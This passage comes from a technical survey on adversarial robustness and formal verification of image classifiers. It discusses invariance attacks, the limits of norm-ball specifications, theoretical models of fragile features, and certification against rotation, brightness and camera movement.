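A norm ball can also contain images that people would label differently from the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied invariance attacks, which change an image so that people give it a new label while the classifier keeps the old one. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

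Forty people then labelled the images. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits. The table gives the success rates and, for the program's successful images, how often two networks' labels matched the new human label. The ℓ0 attack limits how many pixels change, and its successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels out of 784.

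| Attack | Human label changed | Undefended network agreed | Adversarially trained network agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, by program | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by program | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by program | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

The adversarially trained network is from Mądry and colleagues, who trained it with PGD. Only the radius of 0.3 is within the limits it was trained for. The agreement figures at the two ℓ∞ radii are based on only 21 and 37 images, but all five robust networks in the study agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on every automated attack.

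Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained to be provably robust. Its certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.4 was 87%. On the program's 100 images at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but the property it guaranteed rested on the mistaken assumption that the original label remained right throughout the ball.

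A network can score 87% against a requirement that is partly wrong because certified accuracy compares the network's prediction at every point in the ball with the original image's label, even where people would label the point differently. MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, so crude features work better on them than on handwriting in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even if an attacker can change every pixel's value by 0.4. A network that relies on such features can gain certified accuracy while becoming worse at reading digits.

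A radius of 0.4 is nearly enough to turn any picture grey, but much smaller changes can also make people disagree with the original labels of some colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack against a network that scored 74% on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They estimated from a small study of human labels that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. If this is right, a network with 100% robust accuracy at that radius would disagree with people on some images.

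ImageNet certificates are mostly too small for this to be a serious problem yet. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that people chose a different category about 90% of the time when images were altered by an ℓ2 change of length 30, designed using a robust network. The largest radius in the smoothing results was 3. The larger certificates that supporters of scaling hope for would come closer to the size of change that alters people's answers.

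### Why one radius does not suit every image

Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. A ball of radius ε around x is safe to use only if ε is below ε*(x), and ε*(x) varies from image to image.

Suppose the labelled object in an ImageNet photograph fills 20 by 20 pixels, or 1,200 colour values, and painting another object over it changes each value by 0.5. The change has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17. For an object of 150 by 150 pixels, the length is about 130. Painting over a faint object of 20 by 20 pixels might change each value by only 0.08, for a length of 2.8, which is inside a ball of radius 3.

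A harmless change can be larger in ℓ2 distance than any of the changes to the small objects. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.1, shifting the whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes it by about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. Any ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that contains the shifted version also contains the image in which another object has replaced the small one. A network certified at radius 10 could therefore still fail on the shifted photograph, while certification at radius 40 would require the network to give the same output after the object is replaced.

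Giving each image its own radius would prevent the second error but not the first. A better measure of distance might prevent both, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. With such a distance, one example of each class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

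This theorem sets a very high standard, since an aligned distance has to make a photograph of a kitten closer to every other cat than to any dog. A certificate needs only a set of changes that definitely keep the label, and the set may leave out many others that also keep it.

### The case for a partial specification

Defenders of norm balls can accept that no complete specification exists and still think the proofs worth having. If x shows a cat, and so does every image in U(x), then a correct classifier must return "cat" throughout U(x). This is a necessary condition for correctness, and stating it doesn't require defining a cat. Alberti and colleagues give this as a reason for the field's focus on local robustness, which remains well defined for images even when a full specification cannot be written. Cordeiro and colleagues add that robustness covers inputs that are not in the dataset,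 so a network cannot learn it from data alone and someone has to write the property down.

Proofs about ordinary software are also usually partial. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory doesn't show that the program does its job, but it rules out many ways of breaking in. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* recommends that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the data. For a pedestrian detector, one condition might be that any standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian. This condition doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair, but a partial specification is allowed to omit cases. A greater difficulty is that checking the condition on pixels requires definitions of a leg and a head, which are no easier to write than the definition of a pedestrian.

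*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* also describes invariances, a kind of condition that avoids this difficulty. An invariance requires that F(g(x)) = F(x), where F is the classifier and g is some operation on the image, such as moving it one pixel to the right. The operation is defined on pixels, so the condition can be stated without terms such as "leg" and "head". Local robustness has the same form, with g adding any change of length up to ε.

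A classifier that labels every image a cat is invariant to every change, so certified accuracy also requires the right label. The defence also depends on the ball being small enough that the right label is the same throughout, and Tramèr and colleagues show that researchers have sometimes chosen a ball that was too large.

A small ball is also useful as a minimum test. Attackers who can make large changes to a digital image can usually make small ones too, so a network that fails at 4/255 will also fail against them. Passing is much weaker evidence, as the attacks on the MNIST network showed. The test is less relevant to attackers who can only alter physical objects, because stickers and paint don't allow exact control of every pixel. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm balls as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would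 carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions relied on training directly on the norm ball and did not seem to carry over.

Developers can sometimes do without the missing definition by changing the requirement. A car that stops for every obstacle within ten metres also stops for every pedestrian, and engineers can specify obstacle detection in terms of sensors such as radar. This doesn't work if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain AI, evaluates the perception network by whether the whole system meets its specification. Other researchers use simulators or generative models to describe realistic changes, or look for guarantees that need no perturbation set.

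### What specification languages can express

People who build verifiers make some of the same criticisms. Alberti and colleagues, who develop the verification platform CAISAR, say that research still centres on robustness and that even the winners of the verification competition cannot express many other properties. Johnson (2025) asked in *Is Neural Network Verification Useful and What Is Next?* whether the field's progress had been useful so far. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses local robustness as its example to explain what a verification problem is.

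Part of the reason is VNN-LIB, the language the competition uses to state its properties. In version 1.0, a typical property gives a lower and an upper limit for each input value, then sets linear conditions on the outputs. This format suits an ℓ∞ ball, but even that one-line definition takes about two thousand lines for an MNIST-sized image. The language has no way to refer to hidden units or to more than one network at a time.

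*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these limits. It allows several networks in one property, each with several inputs and outputs, and gives access to hidden units. A user can declare two copies of a network and compare their outputs on any two nearby inputs, or compare a network with a compressed version of itself. CAISAR offers a more readable language and translates it for nine verifiers. One of its examples requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 on every allowed input.

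These languages let users state more relationships between numbers, but they don't define what an image shows. A condition in VNN-LIB 2.0 still consists of arithmetic and comparisons on individual values, with no term for "pedestrian". A user could add a second network that recognises pedestrians and refer to its output, but the proof would then depend on that network being right. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases the inputs a network will meet in use also have no precise definition.

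*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form for robustness properties, consisting of a set of allowed inputs, a limit on their distance from the original, and a condition that counts as failure. The form covers a wide range of published attacks because the user chooses all three.

### Hard to prove and hard to state

Proving a property is a separate problem from stating the right one. A verifier that could instantly settle any question about any network would resolve the 2,994 checks that timed out in Kaulen's experiments and confirm the certificates for Zhang's MNIST network at radius 0.4. It would not reveal that people read some of the certified images as different digits. AI systems proved long-open theorems in 2026, which may make proofs about networks easier to find but does not by itself determine which property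 to prove.

Better verifiers could still help indirectly. If proofs took little compute, researchers could propose a set of changes, have the verifier find altered images that change the network's prediction, and ask people whether the original label still fits. If the label no longer fits, the set is too large. People would also need to check altered images that leave the prediction the same, since such images exposed the mistake on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to do this for a few hundred small digits, and photographs in a thousand classes would take far more work.

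## The simplified data and networks of existing theory

Even if everyone agreed on a perturbation set, a theorem about fragility would still need a mathematical description of the images and of the trained network. No such description exists for photographs, and nobody can derive the weights that a long training run will produce. Theorists therefore prove results for artificial data or for simpler networks. How much these results explain about photographs depends on what the simplifications leave out.

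### Strong and weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The d weak features are independent normal variables, each with a small mean, ηy, and variance 1.

With η = 3/√d, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all d weak features has mean 3y/√d and standard deviation 1/√d. This mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 6/√d toward the wrong label moves the mean to −3y/√d, and the accuracy drops to 0.13%. For an ImageNet input, with d = 150,528, the shift is only 0.015. A shift this small can't reverse the strong feature, so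 a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this tradeoff. A classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), so 99% clean accuracy limits robust accuracy to 19%. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so an attacked input whose strong feature is right is indistinguishable from a clean input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the data, and a classifier with 1% error must get at least four fifths of them right. It therefore gets at least four fifths of the matching attacked inputs wrong.

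The theorem covers every possible classifier, including a person, but only for data of this form. If the strong feature were always right, a perfect robust classifier would exist. The independence of the weak features also matters. If every pair of them had a correlation of 0.01 within each class, the standard deviation of the average of 150,528 features would rise from 0.0026 to 0.1, and the accuracy of that average would fall from 99.87% to 53%. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far more correlated than that, so a strong but fragile signal would have to lie in combinations of pixels where the shared variation cancels out.

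*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a model that allows for such combinations. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means and the same covariance, and the most accurate classifier gives most weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose one feature has mean 2y and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02, where the label y is 1 or −1. The best classifier uses weights of 2 and 250 and is almost never wrong, but a change of length 0.12 flips its answer on a typical input. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 97.7% of the time, and flipping its answer typically takes a change of length 2.

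In this model, adversarial training has much the same effect as adding variance in the quiet directions, which makes the classifier rely on them less. (Other work uses Gaussian clouds to study how many examples robust training needs, a question for a later section.)

### Looking for fragile features in photographs

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether real images contain such features. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to each image.

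They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different, randomly chosen label, then replaced its true label with the new one. For example, a picture might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. In a harder version, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people see would learn the wrong answers.

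| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet with broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the tiny changes must contain patterns that also help to identify real images. This would explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have learned similar patterns. In the random-label test, some of the accuracy could come from visible features, because they remain slightly correlated with the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this adds only a little accuracy, and the fixed-label test avoids the problem because its visible features point to the wrong class.

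A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gave weaker evidence. They used an adversarially trained network to build a "robust dataset", whose images were supposed to contain only the features that network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, suggesting that fragility came from the data rather than the training method. But when Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they found only about 12% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the robust dataset still contains fragile features.

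Li and colleagues also question whether the fragile patterns are real features. They trained networks on them by three methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and then fitted a simple classifier on top. In the worst case among these methods and ordinary training, networks trained on the fragile patterns reached 30.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.1% for the robust patterns. This shows that the fragile patterns are much less useful for other tasks. But learning a faint pattern does little to help a network fill in missing pixels, even if the pattern predicts the label well. It does help when the network is trained with labels, as most classifiers are.

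Crawford and colleagues show that fragile features can't fully explain adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether each attack on the original also changed the copies' average output. An attack that did had probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned. They called the adversarial examples from the other attacks bugs of the original network.

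Many of the smallest successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs, while larger ones mostly altered shared features. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the true label for 85.7% of attacks deliberately made not to transfer to copies of the network, but for only 4.5% of standard PGD attacks. Adversarial training protected against both kinds. A theorem about the data alone, like that of Tsipras and colleagues, can't account for the bugs, but a certificate has to rule them out as well.

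### Networks with random weights

Other theorems make no assumption about the images but simplify the network by giving it random weights. In the simplest case, a linear classifier in d dimensions, a random weight vector w is nearly at right angles to any given image x, so the distance from x to the decision boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, is typically about ‖x‖/√d. For an ImageNet input, this is ‖x‖/388. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the distance is about 0.5, which spread evenly changes each pixel value by about a third of a grey level.

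In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that the same scale holds, up to logarithmic factors, for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They also proved that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the adversarial example. For two-layer networks, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) removed the narrowing condition and showed that one step is enough.

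In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They proved that the gradient hardly changes within a ball around the input that reaches past the decision boundary, so the network behaves almost like a random linear classifier there. The number of layers has to stay fixed as the input dimension grows, because a random network whose depth increases fast enough gives nearly the same output for every input. Such a network is robust only because it can barely tell inputs apart.

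The proof requires enormous layers. The narrowest layer must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers. If the widest layer has a million units, that logarithm is about 14, so even with one hidden layer the narrowest would need more than 14²⁴⁰ units, a number with more than 270 digits. Proofs of this kind rarely try to find the best constants, so the effect may well appear in networks of ordinary size, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

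De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound on the distance from a given image to the decision boundary. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this distance is very unlikely to be much smaller than ‖x‖/√d. They describe this as a robustness guarantee, while Bartlett and colleagues describe a similar distance as a weakness. Theorems about data on high-dimensional spheres, covered in a later section, give distances of the same scale.

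De Palma and colleagues then trained networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and one group of five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. On MNIST, the distance from test images to the boundary was about the same as before training. On CIFAR-10, training reduced it by a factor of about three. In a similar MNIST experiment, Daniely and Schacham scaled the images to length 28, so that the predicted distance was 1, and found most adversarial examples within a few units of the original images.

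Random weights therefore give roughly the right scale for some ordinary networks on small two-class problems, but they don't limit what training can achieve. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 29% of ImageNet images at radius 3, about six times the distance of 0.5 estimated above. The theorems assume that the weights are unrelated to the images, whereas training relates them. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, and the measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* suggest that they may not do so in the directions attackers use.

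### When training chooses the fragile solution

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the weak features in their model of strong and weak features are made slightly stronger, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data but less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives accuracy p both on clean data and under attack. Ordinary training produces the fragile classifier because it is more accurate on clean data.

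Ilyas and colleagues describe a different case, in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Many other classifiers are also perfectly accurate on the clean data, and ordinary training produces a fragile one.

Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2022 that every two-layer ReLU network that gradient descent can converge to is fragile, in the limit of very small steps and on training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. When many networks fit such data, gradient descent tends towards those that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of their weights. This margin is measured in the network's output, so a wide margin does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the input.

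A linear classifier shows why. Suppose there are m training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1, each of length √d and exactly at right angles to the others. The linear classifier with the widest margin uses weights proportional to

w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ.

The linear classifier gives each training input a score of size d on the correct side, and its weight vector w has length √(md), so each input is √(d/m) from the boundary. This distance shrinks as the number of examples, m, grows, because an attacker can move a little toward every example of the other class at once. But any two training inputs are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest one has a boundary no closer than √(d/2) to any of them. With 200 examples, that is at least ten times the linear classifier's distance. A two-layer network can match this robustness up to a constant factor, but gradient descent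 finds one that can be fooled at about the same distance as the linear classifier.

ImageNet doesn't meet the assumption about right angles, because it has about 1.28 million training images and a space of 150,528 dimensions can hold only 150,528 vectors at right angles to one another. In 2023 Spencer Frei and colleagues relaxed the condition by letting the data form clusters, with only the cluster centres nearly at right angles. They proved that the trained network classifies new examples well but is still fragile, so overfitting is not the cause of the fragility. However, photographs of dogs don't cluster around one average picture in pixel space.

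The result also depends on the type of unit. Hancheng Min and René Vidal proved in 2024 that gradient training on similar clusters can find a robust network if the ReLU units are replaced by units that raise the ReLU output to a higher power. These theorems therefore don't show that gradient descent always produces fragile networks.

### Feature purification

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed a mechanism in *Feature Purification* (2020) for why ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to adversarial examples and how adversarial training makes them more robust. They used a sparse-coding model, in which each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large fixed collection, plus noise. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and the label depends on which ones are present. They proved that the hidden units of a two-layer ReLU network learn the correct patterns under ordinary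 training, but that each unit also picks up a faint mixture of many others.

Suppose the collection has 10,000 patterns of length 1, and a unit that should respond to one of them also has a weight of 0.01 on each of the others, with varying signs. If an input contains ten patterns, the unwanted weights typically add only about 0.03 to the unit's response. But together these weights form a vector of length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so an attacker who moves the input by 0.5 in that direction adds 0.5 to the response. The unwanted weights do almost no harm on clean inputs, so ordinary training does little to remove them.

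Adversarial training does remove it, and the network is then provably robust to every change up to the same size, even though training uses a simple gradient attack. No linear classifier can achieve this on the same data. The result is close to the kind of learning theorem that would be useful for photographs, since it starts from random weights and ends with a robust network. Allen-Zhu and Li also found signs of purification in networks trained on CIFAR-10. But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and data from the sparse-coding model. Small patches of photographs look roughly like sums of a few simple patterns, such as edges, but no one knows a fixed collection of patterns whose presence determines whether a photograph shows a dog.

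*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a related explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training, so their results don't show whether reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

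| Work | Assumption | Theorem | Gap from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | One strong feature and many independent weak ones | High clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy | Pixels are correlated, and visible features may be fully reliable |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Two Gaussian clouds | Fragility comes from directions with little variation | Photographs are not Gaussian |
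| Bartlett and colleagues | Random weights, fixed depth, enormous width | A change of about ‖x‖/√d flips the output | No training |
| De Palma and colleagues | Random weights, infinite width | The boundary is rarely much closer than ‖x‖/√d | No training |
| Vardi and colleagues | Two layers, inputs nearly at right angles | Training finds a fragile network although a robust one exists | Photographs overlap, and deep networks have many layers |
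| Allen-Zhu and Li | Two layers, sparse sums of fixed patterns | Adversarial training removes the mixtures that cause fragility | No known collection of patterns defines an object |

### A theory that can be measured on real networks

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that label with a probability above 0.9. They estimate how many dimensions this set fills, a quantity that can be measured on a trained classifier. They hypothesize that networks are fragile because these sets fill so much of the input space that every image lies close to the set for every class.

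To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. If they vary in only two directions, and one has nine times the variance of the other, the ratio is only 1.2. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first about half the time on a line, but only about once in a thousand times in ten dimensions. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension,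 so for these sets the method gives only a lower bound.

| Inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | – |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – |

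An ellipsoid model connects dimension to distance. Salvatore and colleagues place a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and estimate its squared distance from a random point as

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two random points in the cube differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each coordinate. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces that difference. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers about R of this.

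For CIFAR-10, with half-axes between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises to 3,072. The formula gives about 11 at full dimension because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the maximum ℓ2 length of the usual CIFAR-10 attack, so the model alone does not explain why such small attacks succeed. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of about 470, nearly as far as a single point, so size matters as much as dimension.

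Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. In the more robust networks, classes had lower dimensions and random noise had to move further to reach them. Samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were sometimes recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Most of the theorems above don't provide a single measure that tracks robustness across so many networks.

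However, part of the correlation may come from the sampling method. A finite sample of N noise images has a measured participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). For a million images of pure noise, this is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks. Noise images need so little change before those networks classify them with confidence that the resulting samples are still almost pure noise. This confirms that noise lies very close to every class, but it also means that the dimension and the distance partly measure the same thing.

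Strictly speaking, the set of inputs above the threshold has full dimension for every network, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any input above the threshold has a small ball around it that is also above the threshold. The two measures describe the shape of a cloud of sampled points. A classifier that is confident throughout a norm ball around each photograph would have a full-dimensional set too. The figure of about 20 comes from photographs in a dataset, but people would also recognise a cat in countless noisy or distorted images that no dataset contains.

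The fixed threshold of 0.9 could also lower the measured dimension of the robust networks. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give the correct class only 60% to 70% probability on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give it 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects inputs with unusually high confidence for the robust networks but typical confidence for the ordinary network.

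Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness requires a lower dimension, but adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks specifically to have a low dimension. Training a network that way and then attacking it would test the hypothesis much better.

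## Specifying realistic changes with generative models and scene geometry

Norm balls and most of the theory above measure a change to an image by the distance between pixel values. Another option is to describe the change by its cause. If a camera tilts by ten degrees, nearly every pixel value changes, but a single number, the angle, determines the new image. A proof that covers every angle up to ten degrees is easier to use than one about ℓ2 distance, because an engineer can check how far the camera's mount can move.

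The difficulty in specifying a realistic change is defining the set of images it can produce. A formula is enough for rotation or brightness, but moving the camera requires a 3D model of the scene. For fog or snow, researchers train a network to generate the images.

### Rotation, blur and brightness

Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a transformation with parameter α, such as a rotation by α degrees. The perturbation set is the curve that φ(x, α) traces through the space of images as α varies. This curve can be very long. For example, adding 0.4 to every value of an ImageNet input moves it by an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 × √150,528, or about 155, which is much larger than the radius of any certified ℓ2 ball.

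A box that gives each pixel the range of values it takes during a rotation fits the curve more closely than a ball does. But the box also contains images that combine one pixel's value at 5 degrees of rotation with its neighbour's value at 25 degrees. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Interval bounds certified no images, an earlier method based on linear bounds certified 10.6%, and their own method, TSS, which adapts randomised smoothing, certified 63.6%.

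TSS handles brightness changes by adding the same random amount to every pixel value and taking a vote over many copies. Brightening an image by a and then by b is the same as brightening it by a + b, so the copies of an altered image follow the same distribution as those of the original, shifted along one dimension. The proof by Cohen and colleagues then applies with one dimension instead of 150,528. If the noise has standard deviation τ and a share p of the copies get the label A, the vote still returns A for every brightness change smaller than τΦ⁻¹(p). With τ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, that limit is 0.47 for images of any size.

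Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Changes in brightness or contrast, blur and sideways shifts all qualify. An attacker can add blur but not remove it, so the noise can be one-sided. In this case, exponential noise certifies ln(1/(2(1 − p))) standard deviations, which is 3.9 at p = 0.99, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise. The brightness formula lets pixel values rise above 1 or fall below 0, but a real camera clips them, which loses information. Brightening a clipped image twice therefore no longer equals brightening the original once.

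Rotation is not resolvable. The rotated pixels fall between the points of the original grid, so a program has to interpolate, and two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different image from one of 30. TSS therefore covers the curve with ordinary ℓ2 balls:

1. Rotate the image to many evenly spaced angles.
2. Use smoothing with pixel noise to certify a ball of radius R around each rotated image.
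3. Prove that every rotation in between lies within R of one of these images.

For the last step, the program measures the squared distance to the nearest rotated images at many intermediate angles. If this squared distance can change by at most L per degree, then between two measured angles h degrees apart it can exceed the average of the two measured values by at most Lh/2. Li and colleagues derived L for each photograph from the colours each point passes over as the image turns. They also blacked out everything outside the largest central circle, because new pixels entering at the corners would make the values jump.

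Covering a range of rotations this way takes many balls. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.1, rotating an ImageNet input by a hundredth of a degree changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.5. Balls of radius 0.5 would have to be about 0.02 degrees apart, so a range of 30 degrees either way would need about 3,000 of them, each with up to 10,000 noisy copies. TSS saves time by no longer testing a ball once it is clearly large enough or has clearly failed. It took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

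The table gives results on 500 ImageNet images. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly without any change.

| Allowed change | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
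| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation, ±30°, and brightness, ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

Certifying robustness to brightness changes reduces accuracy very little. Certifying against rotation and scaling requires pixel noise, which lowers accuracy about as much as the attack does. Under scaling attacks, the ordinary network was much more accurate than the certified one, although nobody has proved a guarantee for the ordinary network's accuracy.

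These certificates also cover only exact transformations. Li and colleagues ran a version that allows for a slightly imprecise attacker by permitting an additional change of up to 0.05 in ℓ2 length, and certified 26.6% of images for rotation combined with a brightness change. But rounding a rotated photograph to 256 grey levels changes it by about 0.4 in ℓ2 length, so saving it as an ordinary image file takes it outside the certified set.

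### Moving the camera

When a camera moves forward, near objects grow faster in the picture than distant ones, so the new view cannot be computed from a single photograph. MetaRoom, a dataset of indoor scenes, provides dense 3D point clouds from which a program can draw the view from any position. The 2026 verification competition included 100 MetaRoom properties, for small convolutional networks that sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. Ladner and colleagues give example limits of 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) for camera movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation.

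A vibrating robot would constantly exceed these limits. The benchmark represents each camera movement as a box, bounded by the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. This box has the same problem as the box around a rotation. As the camera moves further, the box contains more images that no camera position could produce.

Smoothing can cover much larger movements. In 2022 Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, who created MetaRoom, took the vote over random camera positions instead of random pixel values. They reported a certified accuracy of 81.7% for movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the scene, ten thousand times the movement in the competition's example. The networks and test images differ, so the comparison is not direct, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. However, the classifier needs images from many positions near the camera's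 own, so a robot with one photograph would have to render the others from an accurate model of the room.

### Learning the perturbation set

No formula or point cloud describes fog well. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start instead from pairs of images, one clean and one altered, and train a network to turn the first into the second. This generator g takes the clean image x and a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, which selects the alteration. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from a small ball of latent vectors:

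U(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

One approach uses a conditional variational autoencoder trained on pairs of images, each containing a clean image and an altered version of it. An encoder compresses each pair into a distribution of latent vectors, and a generator is trained to reconstruct the altered image from a vector drawn from that distribution. A second term in the loss keeps the encoder's distribution close to one that depends on the clean image alone.

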